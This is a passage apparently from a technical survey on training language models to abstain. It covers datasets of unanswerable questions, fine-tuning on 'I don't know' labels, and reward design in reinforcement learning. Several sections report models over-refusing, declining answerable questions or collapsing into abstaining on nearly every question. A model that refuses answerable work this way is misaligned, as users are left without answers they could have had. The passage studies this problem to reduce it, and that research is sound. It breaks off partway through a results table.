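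| Negation | 9% | Pharmacies outsource some work, and the question asks what they have never outsourced. |
| Impossible condition | 4% | An army left a city but later returned for good, and the question asks when it left for good. |
| Other missing information | 24% | Researchers linked a bacterium to the Black Death, and the question asks who discovered the bacterium. |
| Answerable after all | 7% | |

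Half of the unanswerable questions in the sample involve swaps, antonyms or negations, which simple rules can imitate. The rest are harder to produce by rule because they depend on the meaning of the passage.

Rajpurkar and colleagues then compared the human-written negatives with two kinds generated automatically. One paired questions with other paragraphs from the same article, chosen by word overlap. The other replaced names and numbers with similar words, and nouns and adjectives with antonyms. For each kind of negative, they trained three systems and tested them on that same kind. The table shows F1, which here measures the word overlap between a system's answer and the correct one. On a negative, abstaining scores full marks and any answer scores zero.

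| System | Other paragraph from the article | Word swaps | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF-No-Answer | 76.6 | 84.8 | 62.6 |
| DocQA | 79.2 | 84.8 | 64.8 |
| DocQA with ELMo | 83.0 | 89.6 | 67.6 |

The best score on the human-written questions was at least 15 points lower than the best score on either automatic kind. Word swaps were the easiest, even though they left the passage unchanged, probably because the replacement words often didn't appear in the passage. Swapping in entities from the same passage avoids this problem. About half of the systems' wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible answers that crowd workers had marked.

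On the test set, the best system scored 66.3, compared with 89.5 for people and 48.9 for a system that always abstained. Later models nearly closed the gap. In Gautam and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa-large scored 88.8 on the development set, where people had scored 89.0. Adding 47,624 entity swaps to the training data raised the F1 of an older model, BERT-large, from 81.2 to 83.6, but did not improve RoBERTa-large.

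Unanswerable questions written by people can still contain cues in their wording. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, trained a classifier that was given the questions without the passages. It labeled 63 percent of SQuAD 2.0 questions correctly, compared with about half for guessing. Accuracy was above 70 percent on two collections of naturally occurring questions, so these cues don't always come from artificial construction. Some real questions are unanswerable because of how they are worded, such as one that refers to "the following" options without listing any.

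### Writing with one model and checking with another

Paying people to write tens of thousands of questions is expensive, and the questions cover only one set of documents. Newer pipelines use language models to write unanswerable questions for any collection. These pipelines need a source of facts outside the documents and a way to check that the documents don't contain them.

UAEval4RAG, the benchmark in which Peng and colleagues defined six kinds of unanswerable request, uses news articles to create questions for its "out-of-database" category. A language model extracts key phrases from the documents, and the pipeline searches for recent articles about them. For the bank, the phrase "withdrawals abroad" might lead to an article about a new tax on foreign withdrawals. The model writes a question and answer from the article. The pipeline then retrieves the most relevant passages from the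 bank's pages, and the model confirms that none of them contains the answer. Three of the researchers checked samples from all six categories and found that 92 percent of the requests fit the definition of their category.

Peng and colleagues rate this category as easy. In their comparison of language models, between 77 and 97 percent of each model's responses to it were acceptable. A model may be able to tell from the date or subject of a question about last week's news that the documents don't cover it. The label also means only that the documents lack the answer, and a model may already know it. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 correctly answered about a third of the questions they generated with this pipeline.

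Their alternative combines two to six extracts, at least one of which comes from outside the collection. Some of the resulting questions are partly answerable. For example, a customer might ask how their bank's fee for withdrawing cash abroad compares with a rival's, when the help pages give only the bank's own fee. Such a question shares more with the documents than one based entirely on outside news. GPT-5 answered 18 percent of the new questions correctly, so some labels still didn't match what the model could answer.

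The ELOQ pipeline, from a different team, invents its missing facts instead of finding them. It starts from 2,000 news articles and works in five steps:

1. A language model lists the main claims in an article.
2. The pipeline hides a third of the claims, and the model guesses what they said without seeing the article. It does the same with the other two thirds and repeats the process for several rounds, so that guesses gradually replace the original claims.
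3. The model discards any guess that the article supports.
4. It turns each remaining guess into a question of 13 to 18 words.
5. It checks the questions against the article and discards those that the article answers.

The model might guess from the bank's passage that the bank refunds the fee to students, which would lead to the question about students in the first table. Annotators checked 216 questions, both answerable and unanswerable, and found that 94.9 percent of the labels were correct. The unanswerable questions also stay close to their source, as five search methods ranked the original article first for 46 to 56 percent of them.

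Answerable and unanswerable questions in the dataset both average 16 words, so length does little to distinguish them, but the prompts may introduce another cue. For answerable questions, the model has instructions to avoid people, places and organizations that the article doesn't mention. For unanswerable ones, the final check looks for such names. A detector could therefore do well by searching for names that aren't in the article. It would then miss the question about students if the bank's page mentioned students in another context.

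Small edits to existing questions avoid some of these differences. In *InSight-doc*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about long documents from page images. To make negative examples, they gave GPT-5-nano an answerable question, its answer and the relevant pages, and asked for a small, natural change that would make the question unanswerable. Typical changes replace a date, a value or one side of a comparison. The prompt rules out nonsense and questions about missing pages.

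A second model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview, then reads a wider range of pages from the document. It rejects questions that are ambiguous, malformed, or answerable from those pages or from general knowledge. Only questions with missing evidence, or ones that don't match the document, go into the training set. This check should catch many errors like the one about the Japanese launch, although it could still miss an answer on a page outside the range.

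These edited questions account for 3,196 of the 3,697 negatives in the fine-tuning set and about half of those in the reinforcement-learning set. Most of the others come from real mismatches, such as questions based on a scientific paper when the model sees only the poster about it. Li and colleagues also added 2,176 answerable multiple-choice questions in which "not enough information" is one of the wrong options, so that the model couldn't learn to choose that option whenever it appeared.

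*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), a test set, takes the strictest precautions against wording cues. It contains 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions from a wiki about the video game Minecraft. The system under test can search only pages from before April 2025, and the unanswerable questions concern items that got their own pages later. One model writes both kinds of question through the same sequence of prompts, and another verifies them. The researchers tried three models as writers and kept the one whose answerable and unanswerable questions were hardest to tell apart by wording. They dropped questions containing "new", "recently", a month or a year. They also reviewed every unanswerable candidate by hand, removing 21 that were malformed and finding none that the older pages answered.

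Each question opens with a short scene based on the older pages, such as riding a horse across the plains, and then asks about something newer, such as the protection that copper horse armor provides. The scene makes the search return related passages that don't contain the answer. When Thakur and colleagues removed the scenes, all ten models tested correctly abstained more often, which suggests that related text makes missing information harder to notice. The questions may still contain one cue that they are unanswerable, because the name of a new item might not appear anywhere in the older pages.

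Synthetic questions can be unrealistic even after they have been checked. *EARS* (2026) cautions that altered queries may not reflect what users ask or the limits that make a request unanswerable in practice. Conversations with a bank's customers avoid that problem, but someone has to label them.

### Removing facts from a database

Developers can remove an answer from a structured database without changing the question. Suppose the bank's database links branches to employees through a relation called "managed by". To answer "Who manages the Elm Street branch?", a system translates the question into a formal query that looks for *x* in the fact (Elm Street branch, managed by, *x*). The question is answerable if the database permits a valid query and the query returns something, and deleting parts of the database can make either condition fail.

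| What the developer deletes | Is a valid query possible? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Ana Silva |
| The fact that Ana Silva manages the branch | Yes | Empty |
| Ana Silva's entire record | Yes | Empty |
| The Elm Street branch | No | None |
| The relation "managed by" | No | None |

A system can in principle discover a missing relation from the list of relations alone, because the database has no place to record the answer. A missing fact doesn't show in that list, so the system finds the gap only after writing and running the right query. Even then, an empty result doesn't mean that the branch has no manager. The bank can fix a missing fact by adding an entry, but it must change the database's design to add a missing relation. Help pages have no list of relations, so a system that reads them can't easily tell a subject that the bank never documents from a detail that one page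 leaves out.

The two gaps also lead systems to different errors. In *Iterative Repair with Weak Verifiers for Few-shot Transfer in KBQA with Unanswerability*, Sawhney, Yadav and colleagues (2024) give the example of a question about which book Quentin Blake illustrated. If the database has no relation for illustrators, a system may use the one for writers or designers, either of which returns a real but wrong book. If the relation exists but the fact is missing, the right query returns nothing, and a system built on the assumption that every question has an answer will discard that query and try another.

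In *Do I have the Knowledge to Answer?*, Patidar, Faldu and colleagues (2022) built GrailQAbility, a dataset of 50,507 questions, by deleting entity types, relations, entities and facts in turn until a third of the questions were unanswerable. They deleted obscure items more often than popular ones because real databases are more likely to lack the obscure ones. They counted a question with several answers as unanswerable only once they had broken the path to every answer. *MissDiag* (2026) deletes more selectively, removing links at random, near the start of the reasoning, near the answer or by relation. It then runs the same system on the complete and incomplete versions to measure how much each kind of gap hurts performance.

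A question's wording doesn't show that something was deleted from the database, but deletion creates a different shortcut. If the developer deletes "managed by" before making both the training and test sets, a model can memorize that questions about managers have no answer, without checking the database. Patidar and colleagues therefore made sure that 53 percent of the unanswerable questions in their development and test sets involve a missing item that isn't covered by any comparable unanswerable question in the training set.

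Training a system on questions with missing relations and questions with missing facts doesn't guarantee that it can tell them apart. *RetinaQA* (Faldu, Bhattacharya and Mausam, 2024) tested an earlier system, Pangu, after training it on answerable and unanswerable questions and adding a rejection threshold. Pangu correctly reported that no query was possible for 78 percent of the questions with a missing relation. For questions with a missing fact, it returned no answer about 70 percent of the time but wrote the right query only 1 percent of the time, so nearly all of its correct abstentions on these questions had the wrong explanation.

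Pangu builds its queries by following facts in the database, so when a fact is deleted, it can't find the query that would show the fact is missing. Faldu and colleagues' own system also builds queries by filling templates with relations from the database's list, whether or not matching facts exist. It wrote the right query for 76 percent of the questions with a missing fact and recognized 82 percent of those with a missing relation.

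## How is a model taught by example to decline what it has not memorized?

Developers cannot easily delete a chosen fact from a language model's weights the way they can delete an answer from a passage or a database. Instead, they usually test the model and use the questions it gets wrong as examples of what to decline.

### Turning test results into labels

The basic recipe has five steps:

1. Collect questions with reference answers.
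2. Have the model answer each question several times, with enough randomness that its answers can differ.
3. Grade the answers and compute the share that are correct.
4. If the share reaches a chosen cut-off, label the question known and keep the reference answer as the training target. Otherwise, label it unknown and make the target "I don't know".
5. Fine-tune the original model on these questions and targets.

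Suppose the bank's language model answers each of these six questions ten times.

| Question | Correct answers out of ten | Cut-off 0.1 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which letters begin a German IBAN? | 10 | Known | Known | Known |
| In which city is the European Central Bank? | 9 | Known | Known | Unknown |
| What is the currency of Albania? | 6 | Known | Known | Unknown |
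| When was Sweden's central bank founded? | 3 | Known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Who designed the main branch? | 0 (ten different names) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| In which city is the Bank for International Settlements? | 0 ("Geneva" every time) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Raising the cut-off from 0.1 to 1.0 increases the number of negatives from two to five. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) applies the method to trivia questions, with ten sampled answers for each. By default it uses the strictest cut-off, 1.0, which counts a question as known only if all ten answers are correct. With that cut-off, the bank's model would learn to decline the question about the European Central Bank, even though it answers correctly nine times in ten.

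The best cut-off depends on how bad an error is. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, a bank that considers an error nine times as bad as a correct answer is good would set the cut-off near 0.9.

The last two questions get the same label at every cut-off, but the model fails them in different ways. It has no stored answer for who designed the branch, but it consistently places the Bank for International Settlements in the wrong Swiss city (the right one is Basel). This difference affects what the model can learn from the labels.

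### R-Tuning

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), which later researchers often use as a baseline, needs only one answer from the model per question. That answer is compared with the reference to decide whether the model knew it. In the main version, every training example contains the correct answer, followed by a question about whether the model is sure and the reply "I am sure" or "I am unsure". A variant replaces the answers to unknown questions with phrases such as "It is not known", as in the recipe above.

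This variant was trained on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and tested on both the subject areas used in training and new ones. In the new areas, LLaMA-13B answered 30 percent of the questions and got 76 percent of those right. A copy trained on the correct answers alone answered every question and got 42 percent right. R-Tuning made the answers more reliable, but the model answered only about 23 of every hundred questions correctly, compared with 42 for the copy. The method also needs a capable starting model. On multiple-choice exam questions in new areas, OpenLLaMA-3B answered 2.4 percent of the questions and got a quarter of those right, about what guessing would achieve.

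Zhang and colleagues describe refusal as a "meta-skill" that carries over from one task to another. They trained models on five datasets and tested them on a sixth, where models trained with R-Tuning were better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones than models given ordinary fine-tuning. After R-Tuning, LLaMA-13B declined 96 to 98 percent of the questions in three collections of unanswerable questions, compared with 2 to 12 percent after ordinary fine-tuning.

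The second result is weaker than it looks. The researchers used only unanswerable questions from these collections, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100 percent. Many of the questions are also about invented things, such as the lifespan of a creature called Leogoteo, and an unfamiliar name may be enough to make the model decline.

The training questions contained a similar clue. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less accurately. LLaMA-13B's perplexity was 81 on the exam questions labeled unknown and 22 on those labeled known. A model could therefore predict many labels from how unfamiliar the question looked, without assessing its own answer. However, two of the five datasets showed the reverse pattern for some models.

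Another version of R-Tuning labels questions without checking whether the model's answers are correct. It samples ten answers and computes their entropy,

*u* = −Σ *pⱼ* ln *pⱼ*,

where *pⱼ* is the share of the samples that give answer *j*. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get "I am unsure". Ten different architects give an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.3, while "Geneva" ten times gives zero, the same as ten correct answers. The method would therefore train the bank's model to reply "Basel" and add "I am sure", although the model had never given that answer. Even so, this version ranked answers better than the original in eight of twelve comparisons, which suggests that consistent errors were too rare in these datasets to outweigh the benefit of sampling more answers.

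### Labels that are wrong or become outdated

A single answer is an unreliable test of knowledge. A model that guesses at random among four options will be right on about a quarter of the questions it doesn't know, and those will be labeled "known". Requiring ten correct answers out of ten reduces the chance of this error to about one in a million per question if the guesses are independent. However, if a model answers a question correctly 95 percent of the time, the stricter rule will still label it "unknown" about 40 percent of the time, since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60. Sampling more answers doesn't help when a model makes the same lucky guess every time.

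Mislabeled and borderline questions can make a model too cautious. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) report that the basic recipe reduced accuracy from 45.1 to 28.6 percent on TriviaQA and from 24.7 to 15.9 percent on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They attribute this over-refusal to two conflicts in the training data, one of which is that pairs of questions with very similar internal representations often have opposite labels. Learning to decline one question in such a pair makes the model more likely to decline the other.

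The other conflict arises because fine-tuning changes what the model can answer. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on the exam questions it already answered most correctly and confidently, then tested it again. The probability it gave the right option rose for 69 percent of the questions where that probability had been below 0.5. Training can apparently make existing knowledge easier to retrieve, but the target answer for these questions is still "I don't know". The 69 percent is an upper limit on the share of outdated labels, because a small rise doesn't make an unknown question known.

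CRaFT runs this trial round of fine-tuning first and discards unknown questions whose scores improve. From the rest, it keeps the known questions with the most certain answers from the model and the unknown questions with the least certain ones. This removes many borderline cases, but it would probably also remove the question that the bank's model always answers with "Geneva". The model would then be trained on few questions that it should decline but answers confidently and wrongly.

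A method called GeoDe selects examples by the model's internal state instead. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, point out that labels based on correctness also contain errors caused by lucky guesses and badly formatted answers. They had a model answer 10,000 TriviaQA questions and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to predict which ones it would get right. For a question with activations **x**, the probe computes **w** · **x** + *b*, where **w** and *b* are learned, and predicts "known" if the result is positive. The distance from the boundary between known and unknown is

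*d* = |**w** · **x** + *b*| / ‖**w**‖.

The method applies the probe to new questions, keeps the quarter farthest from the boundary, and uses the probe's predictions as their labels. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B after fine-tuning on TriviaQA. The score is the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for answering known questions and one for abstaining on unknown ones.

| Training labels | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ (science exams) | SimpleQA |
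|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the answer (R-Tuning) | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
| Probe's prediction | 75.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 22.6 |
| Probe's prediction, borderline questions dropped | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |

Dropping borderline questions helped on all four datasets. With Qwen3-8B, the same method improved on R-Tuning by less than three points on each. The probe learned from correctness labels, so it can smooth out scattered mistakes in them, but it can't correct an error when the model's activations resemble those for a correct answer. If that happens with the "Geneva" question, the probe will label the question known.

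Developers can avoid guessing which facts a model has memorized by inventing the facts. Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, first train a small set of added weights on statements about fictitious people. They then freeze those weights and train a second set to answer questions using the invented facts. Before the model is used, they remove the first set and keep the second, which should have learned to rely on whatever the model has memorized.

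One proposed way to teach abstention is to vary how many paraphrases of each fact the first add-on sees. Questions about facts with too few paraphrases, or none, get the target "I don't know". The facts are about people who don't exist, so the model can't have learned them anywhere else, which makes these labels much more certain than those from a test. But the labels reflect how often the model has seen a fact, not whether its answer would be wrong.

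### How the answerable examples matter

A model's willingness to abstain depends on all of its training data, including the examples it should answer. *Know the Unknown* (Li, Tang and Yang, 2024) studies this with questions that come with a passage, so "unknown" means that the passage lacks the answer. Its method, uncertainty-sensitive tuning, has two stages. Llama 2 7B first learns to label passages "Sufficient" or "Insufficient". It then trains on answerable questions with an added instruction, such as a word limit, and on responses in which GPT-4 checks whether every instruction has been followed.

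| Training | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 58.3 |
| First stage only | 52.4 | 84.4 |
| First stage, then ordinary answerable questions | 77.0 | 20.9 |
| Both stages | 79.7 | 93.0 |

Training on ordinary answerable questions restored the model's accuracy but almost erased its ability to decline. The second stage avoided this, perhaps because the test also instructed the model to reply "Not Provided" if the passage was insufficient. In another test, where the model had to answer before judging the passage, it recognized 84 percent of insufficient passages after the first stage but only 66 percent after both.

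For parametric knowledge, the content of the answers matters too. An ordinary training response may contain facts that the model never memorized, and imitating it teaches the model to produce such details whether it knows them or not. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tried to remove these facts from 3,468 responses written by people. Their method, Recall Rewrite, works claim by claim:

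1. A stronger model splits each response into separate claims and writes five questions about each factual one.
2. The model they plan to train answers each question twice.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it.
4. The stronger model rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

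For Qwen3-4B, about 79 percent of the factual claims counted as known. After training on the rewritten responses, the model declined to write 252 of 500 requested biographies, compared with 4 after training on the originals. In the biographies it did write, the share of claims that were correct rose from 36 to 56 percent, but the total number of correct claims fell by about half.

Another experiment kept 302 refusals and 1,777 answers in every training set but varied the proportion of factual claims in the answers that the model already knew. When the model knew all the claims, it declined to write 214 of the biographies. It declined 13 when it knew half the claims and 4 when it knew none. The refusals had almost no effect on biographies unless the answers also stayed within the model's knowledge. However, answers with only known claims contained slightly more claims on average, and the experiment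 used only one model.

Becker and colleagues also tested refusals on three sets of questions, half of them unanswerable. Each cell gives the percentage after ordinary fine-tuning, then after Recall Rewrite.

| What makes questions unanswerable | Precision of abstention | Recall of abstention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premises (FalseQA) | 83.1 → 74.0 | 56.6 → 64.1 | 72.6 → 70.8 |
| Invented concepts (NEC) | 79.0 → 71.4 | 43.9 → 66.3 | 66.1 → 69.9 |
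| Nouns replaced with invented ones (RefuNQ) | 67.7 → 62.6 | 50.7 → 79.1 | 63.3 → 65.9 |

The model declined more unanswerable questions of every kind, but it also declined more answerable ones. On RefuNQ, the figures imply that it refused about 47 percent of answerable questions, up from 24 percent. Its accuracy at telling answerable from unanswerable questions improved only on the sets with invented concepts, and fell slightly on questions that combine familiar things in a false premise. This pattern would make sense if the model had learned to notice unfamiliar subjects.

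Some developers label questions without testing the model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on a family of six open language models, describes abstention data labeled by question type. A language model writes factual questions from public sources and filters out faulty ones. A reviewing model then changes the target to "I don't know" if the answer depends on a particular source or an unstated date, such as the calories in a product or a current statistic. Questions about general facts and clearly dated historical facts keep their answers. For the bank, the target for "What is the savings rate?" would become "I don't know", but the question about the founding of Sweden's central bank would keep its answer even if the model had never learned the year.

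The next step partly accounts for what a model knows. The K2 Team generates four responses to each question and keeps those that are fully correct or abstain, so one question can supply both kinds of example. But the responses in its fine-tuning data came mainly from other models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. An abstention therefore probably reflects a gap in the other model's knowledge, and a correct answer may contain a fact that the K2 model lacks.

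The team also used the questions in reinforcement learning for its largest model, alongside other abstention data and instruction-following tasks. This training raised the model's non-hallucination score on a test of factual recall from 15.1 to 20.8. A model scores higher on this measure when it abstains instead of answering wrongly. The score reached 34.9 only after the team merged this specialist model with four others trained on different tasks, so most of the improvement can't be credited to the abstention data alone.

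### Unfamiliar subjects and false associations

All of these methods assume that something inside a model distinguishes questions it will get wrong from those it will get right. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that this holds for only one kind of error. If a model knows nothing about Brenda Johnston, it may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", which is plausible but has no connection to her. If it completes the same sentence about Barack Obama with "Chicago", the answer is wrong but draws on a real association, because his name and the city's often appear together.

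To separate the two kinds, the researchers turned 12,293 facts from the Wikidata database into sentences for LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B to complete. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name. Attention carries information from one word to another, so the model then had to complete the sentence without what it had retrieved about the subject.

They compared the probabilities of possible next words before and after blocking, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they attributed the error to a false association. If it was smaller, the answer had depended little on the subject, and they counted the error as one about an unfamiliar subject. LLaMA produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 errors from false associations and 7,381 errors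 about unfamiliar subjects.

Inside the model, false associations looked much like correct answers. Both involved a strong flow of information from the subject to the end of the sentence, and both produced confident predictions. Some of this similarity follows from how the researchers defined the groups. But directly altering the model's representation of the subject, without blocking attention, also affected both similarly.

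The researchers then tested five ways of distinguishing errors from correct answers. Three were probes trained on different internal signals, and two used a single number. The table shows AUROC for LLaMA.

| Signal | Unfamiliar subjects | False associations |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of the subject | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Representation of the last word | 0.93 | 0.69 |
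| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject (Wikipedia page views) | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views worked about as well as the answer's probability for detecting errors about unfamiliar subjects, even though they contain no information about the model's answer. Neither was better than guessing at detecting false associations. The probes did somewhat better, so the model's activations contain a weak signal of these errors. Mistral showed the same difference between the two kinds of error.

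Fine-tuning had the same limit. Cheang and colleagues trained one copy of LLaMA to decline 1,000 questions about unfamiliar subjects and another to decline 1,000 questions that had produced false associations. Each copy also trained on 1,000 questions that it should continue to answer. On new questions of the kind each was trained to decline, the first copy declined 82 percent and the second only 33 percent.

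Among questions it had not learned to decline, the first copy refused 28 percent of those that led to false associations and 29.5 percent of those that the original model answered correctly. If training had taught it to detect its own errors, it should have refused far more of the first group. The similar rates suggest that it had learned to recognize unfamiliar subjects instead. The experiment covered only short factual completions and one set of 1,000 examples per copy, so a larger model or more training data might make better use of the weak signal that the probes found.

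The basic recipe can hide this problem because it labels both kinds of error "unknown". In LLaMA's case, 84 percent of the errors concerned unfamiliar subjects, so a model that learned only to recognize unfamiliarity would still match most of the labels. The share of errors caused by false associations rose from about 1 percent among the least popular subjects to about 29 percent among the most popular. A model that performs well on a test of mostly obscure subjects could therefore miss many of its errors on popular ones.

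## How do reinforcement learning rewards teach a model to abstain?

In reinforcement learning, the model answers each training question several times, a grader gives each response a numerical reward, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. If "I don't know" also earns a reward, the model can learn by trial and error which questions to decline. Unlike teaching by example, this doesn't require a developer to label those questions in advance. Such labels can go out of date as training changes what the model can answer.

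### The cut-off set by the rewards

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns *c* and a wrong answer earns 0. A model with chance *q* of being right earns *q* on average by answering and *c* by abstaining, so answering pays when *q* is greater than *c*. For any three rewards, the cut-off is

(*R*_abstain − *R*_wrong) / (*R*_correct − *R*_wrong).

| Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Answering pays when *q* exceeds |
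|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.3 | −1 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0 | −9 | 0.9 |

The first row is the usual right-or-wrong reward, which always favors a guess. The fourth row is the most common three-way reward. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this reward fixes the cut-off at one half for every question. The bank's model gives the right founding date for Sweden's central bank three times in ten, so it should answer that question under the first two rows and decline it under the others.

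These cut-offs describe the best policy for a model that can accurately estimate its chance of being correct. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested the policies that models learn in training. They gave two small models medical exam questions with four options and a fifth, "I don't know". A correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer scored −1, and the reward for abstaining varied. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

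| Reward for abstaining | Cut-off | Granite 2B | Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

At −0.5 the cut-off equals the chance of guessing correctly among four options, so it makes sense that neither model abstained. Granite's abstention at 0.3 is not necessarily a failure of training either. Without the option to abstain, the original Granite model got 47 percent of questions right, and Qwen 67.5 percent. A model that couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would do best to abstain on every question once the cut-off exceeded its overall accuracy, and at 0.3 the cut-off exceeded Granite's accuracy but not Qwen's. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

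On open-ended math problems, Granite never abstained after training with a reward of −0.25. Before training, it had replied "I don't know" to only 0.03 percent of problems, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model produces. To address this, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples in which a random 30 percent of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this model abstained on 39 percent of problems and gave about half as many wrong answers as the original model, but its accuracy was 11 points lower.

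### TruthRL

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, used rewards of 1, 0 and −1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm that compares responses to the same question. Each response gets an advantage,

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

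Suppose the bank's model responds eight times to "Who designed the main branch?", giving six wrong names and abstaining twice. Under a right-or-wrong reward, all eight responses get the same score, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If the reward is instead 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, the mean is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each abstention has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong name has an advantage of −0.6.

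If one response had been correct, the abstentions and the wrong names would all have scored below average under the right-or-wrong reward. This reward can therefore make abstention rarer but never directly reinforces it. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, it soon nearly eliminated abstention.

They trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The table shows percentages for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG's test questions when the model is given retrieved documents. They included R-Tuning, the fine-tuning method, for comparison.

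| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 | 15.2 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 20.8 |
| TruthRL | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 |

TruthRL more than halved wrong answers and improved accuracy. When the model had to rely on parametric knowledge, however, its average accuracy on four benchmarks fell slightly, from 32.1 to 31.0 percent, while wrong answers fell from 53.1 to 20.5 percent. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, TruthRL abstained 84.5 percent of the time, while the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward answered nearly all of them incorrectly.

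Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5. The neutral reward had the highest score for correct minus wrong answers, 37.2 compared with 30.8 and 34.7. This result is weak evidence for a neutral reward in general, because the score itself counts a correct answer as 1, an abstention as 0 and an error as −1. The reward of 0.5 produced the fewest wrong answers, 15.8 percent, so a bank that especially wants to avoid errors might prefer it.

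In another variant, the model received a reward of 1 for abstaining on questions it had failed in all 256 attempts before training. The score dropped to 32.7, which the researchers attribute to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changed.

### How training collapses

If all eight responses to a question are "I don't know", they all earn the same reward. Every advantage is then zero, regardless of the reward for abstaining, so the question contributes nothing to the update. Once this is true of every question, training no longer changes the model, and it continues to abstain on all of them.

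*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines the "abstention trap", in which a model learns to abstain before it has had much chance to discover correct answers. In most groups of responses that included both abstentions and answers, all the answers were wrong, so abstaining had a positive advantage and training pushed the model toward it. With batches of 64 questions and rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 8B was soon abstaining every time.

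A smaller reward for abstaining doesn't necessarily help. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the two abstentions about the architect have an advantage of 1.7 whether abstaining earns 0.05 or 0.9 more than a wrong answer.

This may explain a result in *To Answer or to Abstain*, by Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), who trained agents that search Wikipedia in several steps before answering. When they started from a model with no practice at searching, a reward of 0.05 for abstaining produced an agent that refused 99.9 percent of questions and got none right. With that reward, answering should score better on average than abstaining even at a one-in-ten chance of being right. When they first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 example searches, even a reward of 0.2 led it to refuse only 24 percent of questions. A model that already finds some correct answers is evidently much less likely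 to end up refusing almost everything.

*Abstention as an Action* (2026) derives this kind of collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to the error penalties that Kalai and colleagues recommend. A scoring rule determines which policy is best, but training may never reach that policy. The paper also argues that collapse can disable the KL penalty, which normally pulls a model back toward its behavior before training.

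### Rewards that depend on the question

Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, bases the reward for abstaining on the other responses in the group. If at least one is correct, abstaining receives a penalty of 1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is correct, abstaining receives a reward of 1. The estimate of what the model knows therefore changes as the model is trained.

The resulting cut-off depends on how often the model attempts the question. Suppose it attempts the question in all eight responses, with chance *q* of being right each time. Switching one response to an abstention would earn 1 only if the other seven were all wrong, so in terms of expected reward, answering pays when

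*q* > (1 − *q*)⁷,

or when *q* is above about 0.2. If the other responses abstain half the time, a correct answer is less likely to turn up among them, and the cut-off rises to about 0.3. Abstention under this reward thus makes further abstention more profitable.

Gao and colleagues avoid the trap by training in two stages. In the first stage, half the questions use a right-or-wrong reward, which gives abstaining no advantage when every answer is wrong, and the other half use the adaptive reward. In the second stage, all questions use the adaptive reward. The table shows percentages for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, without documents.

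| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 |
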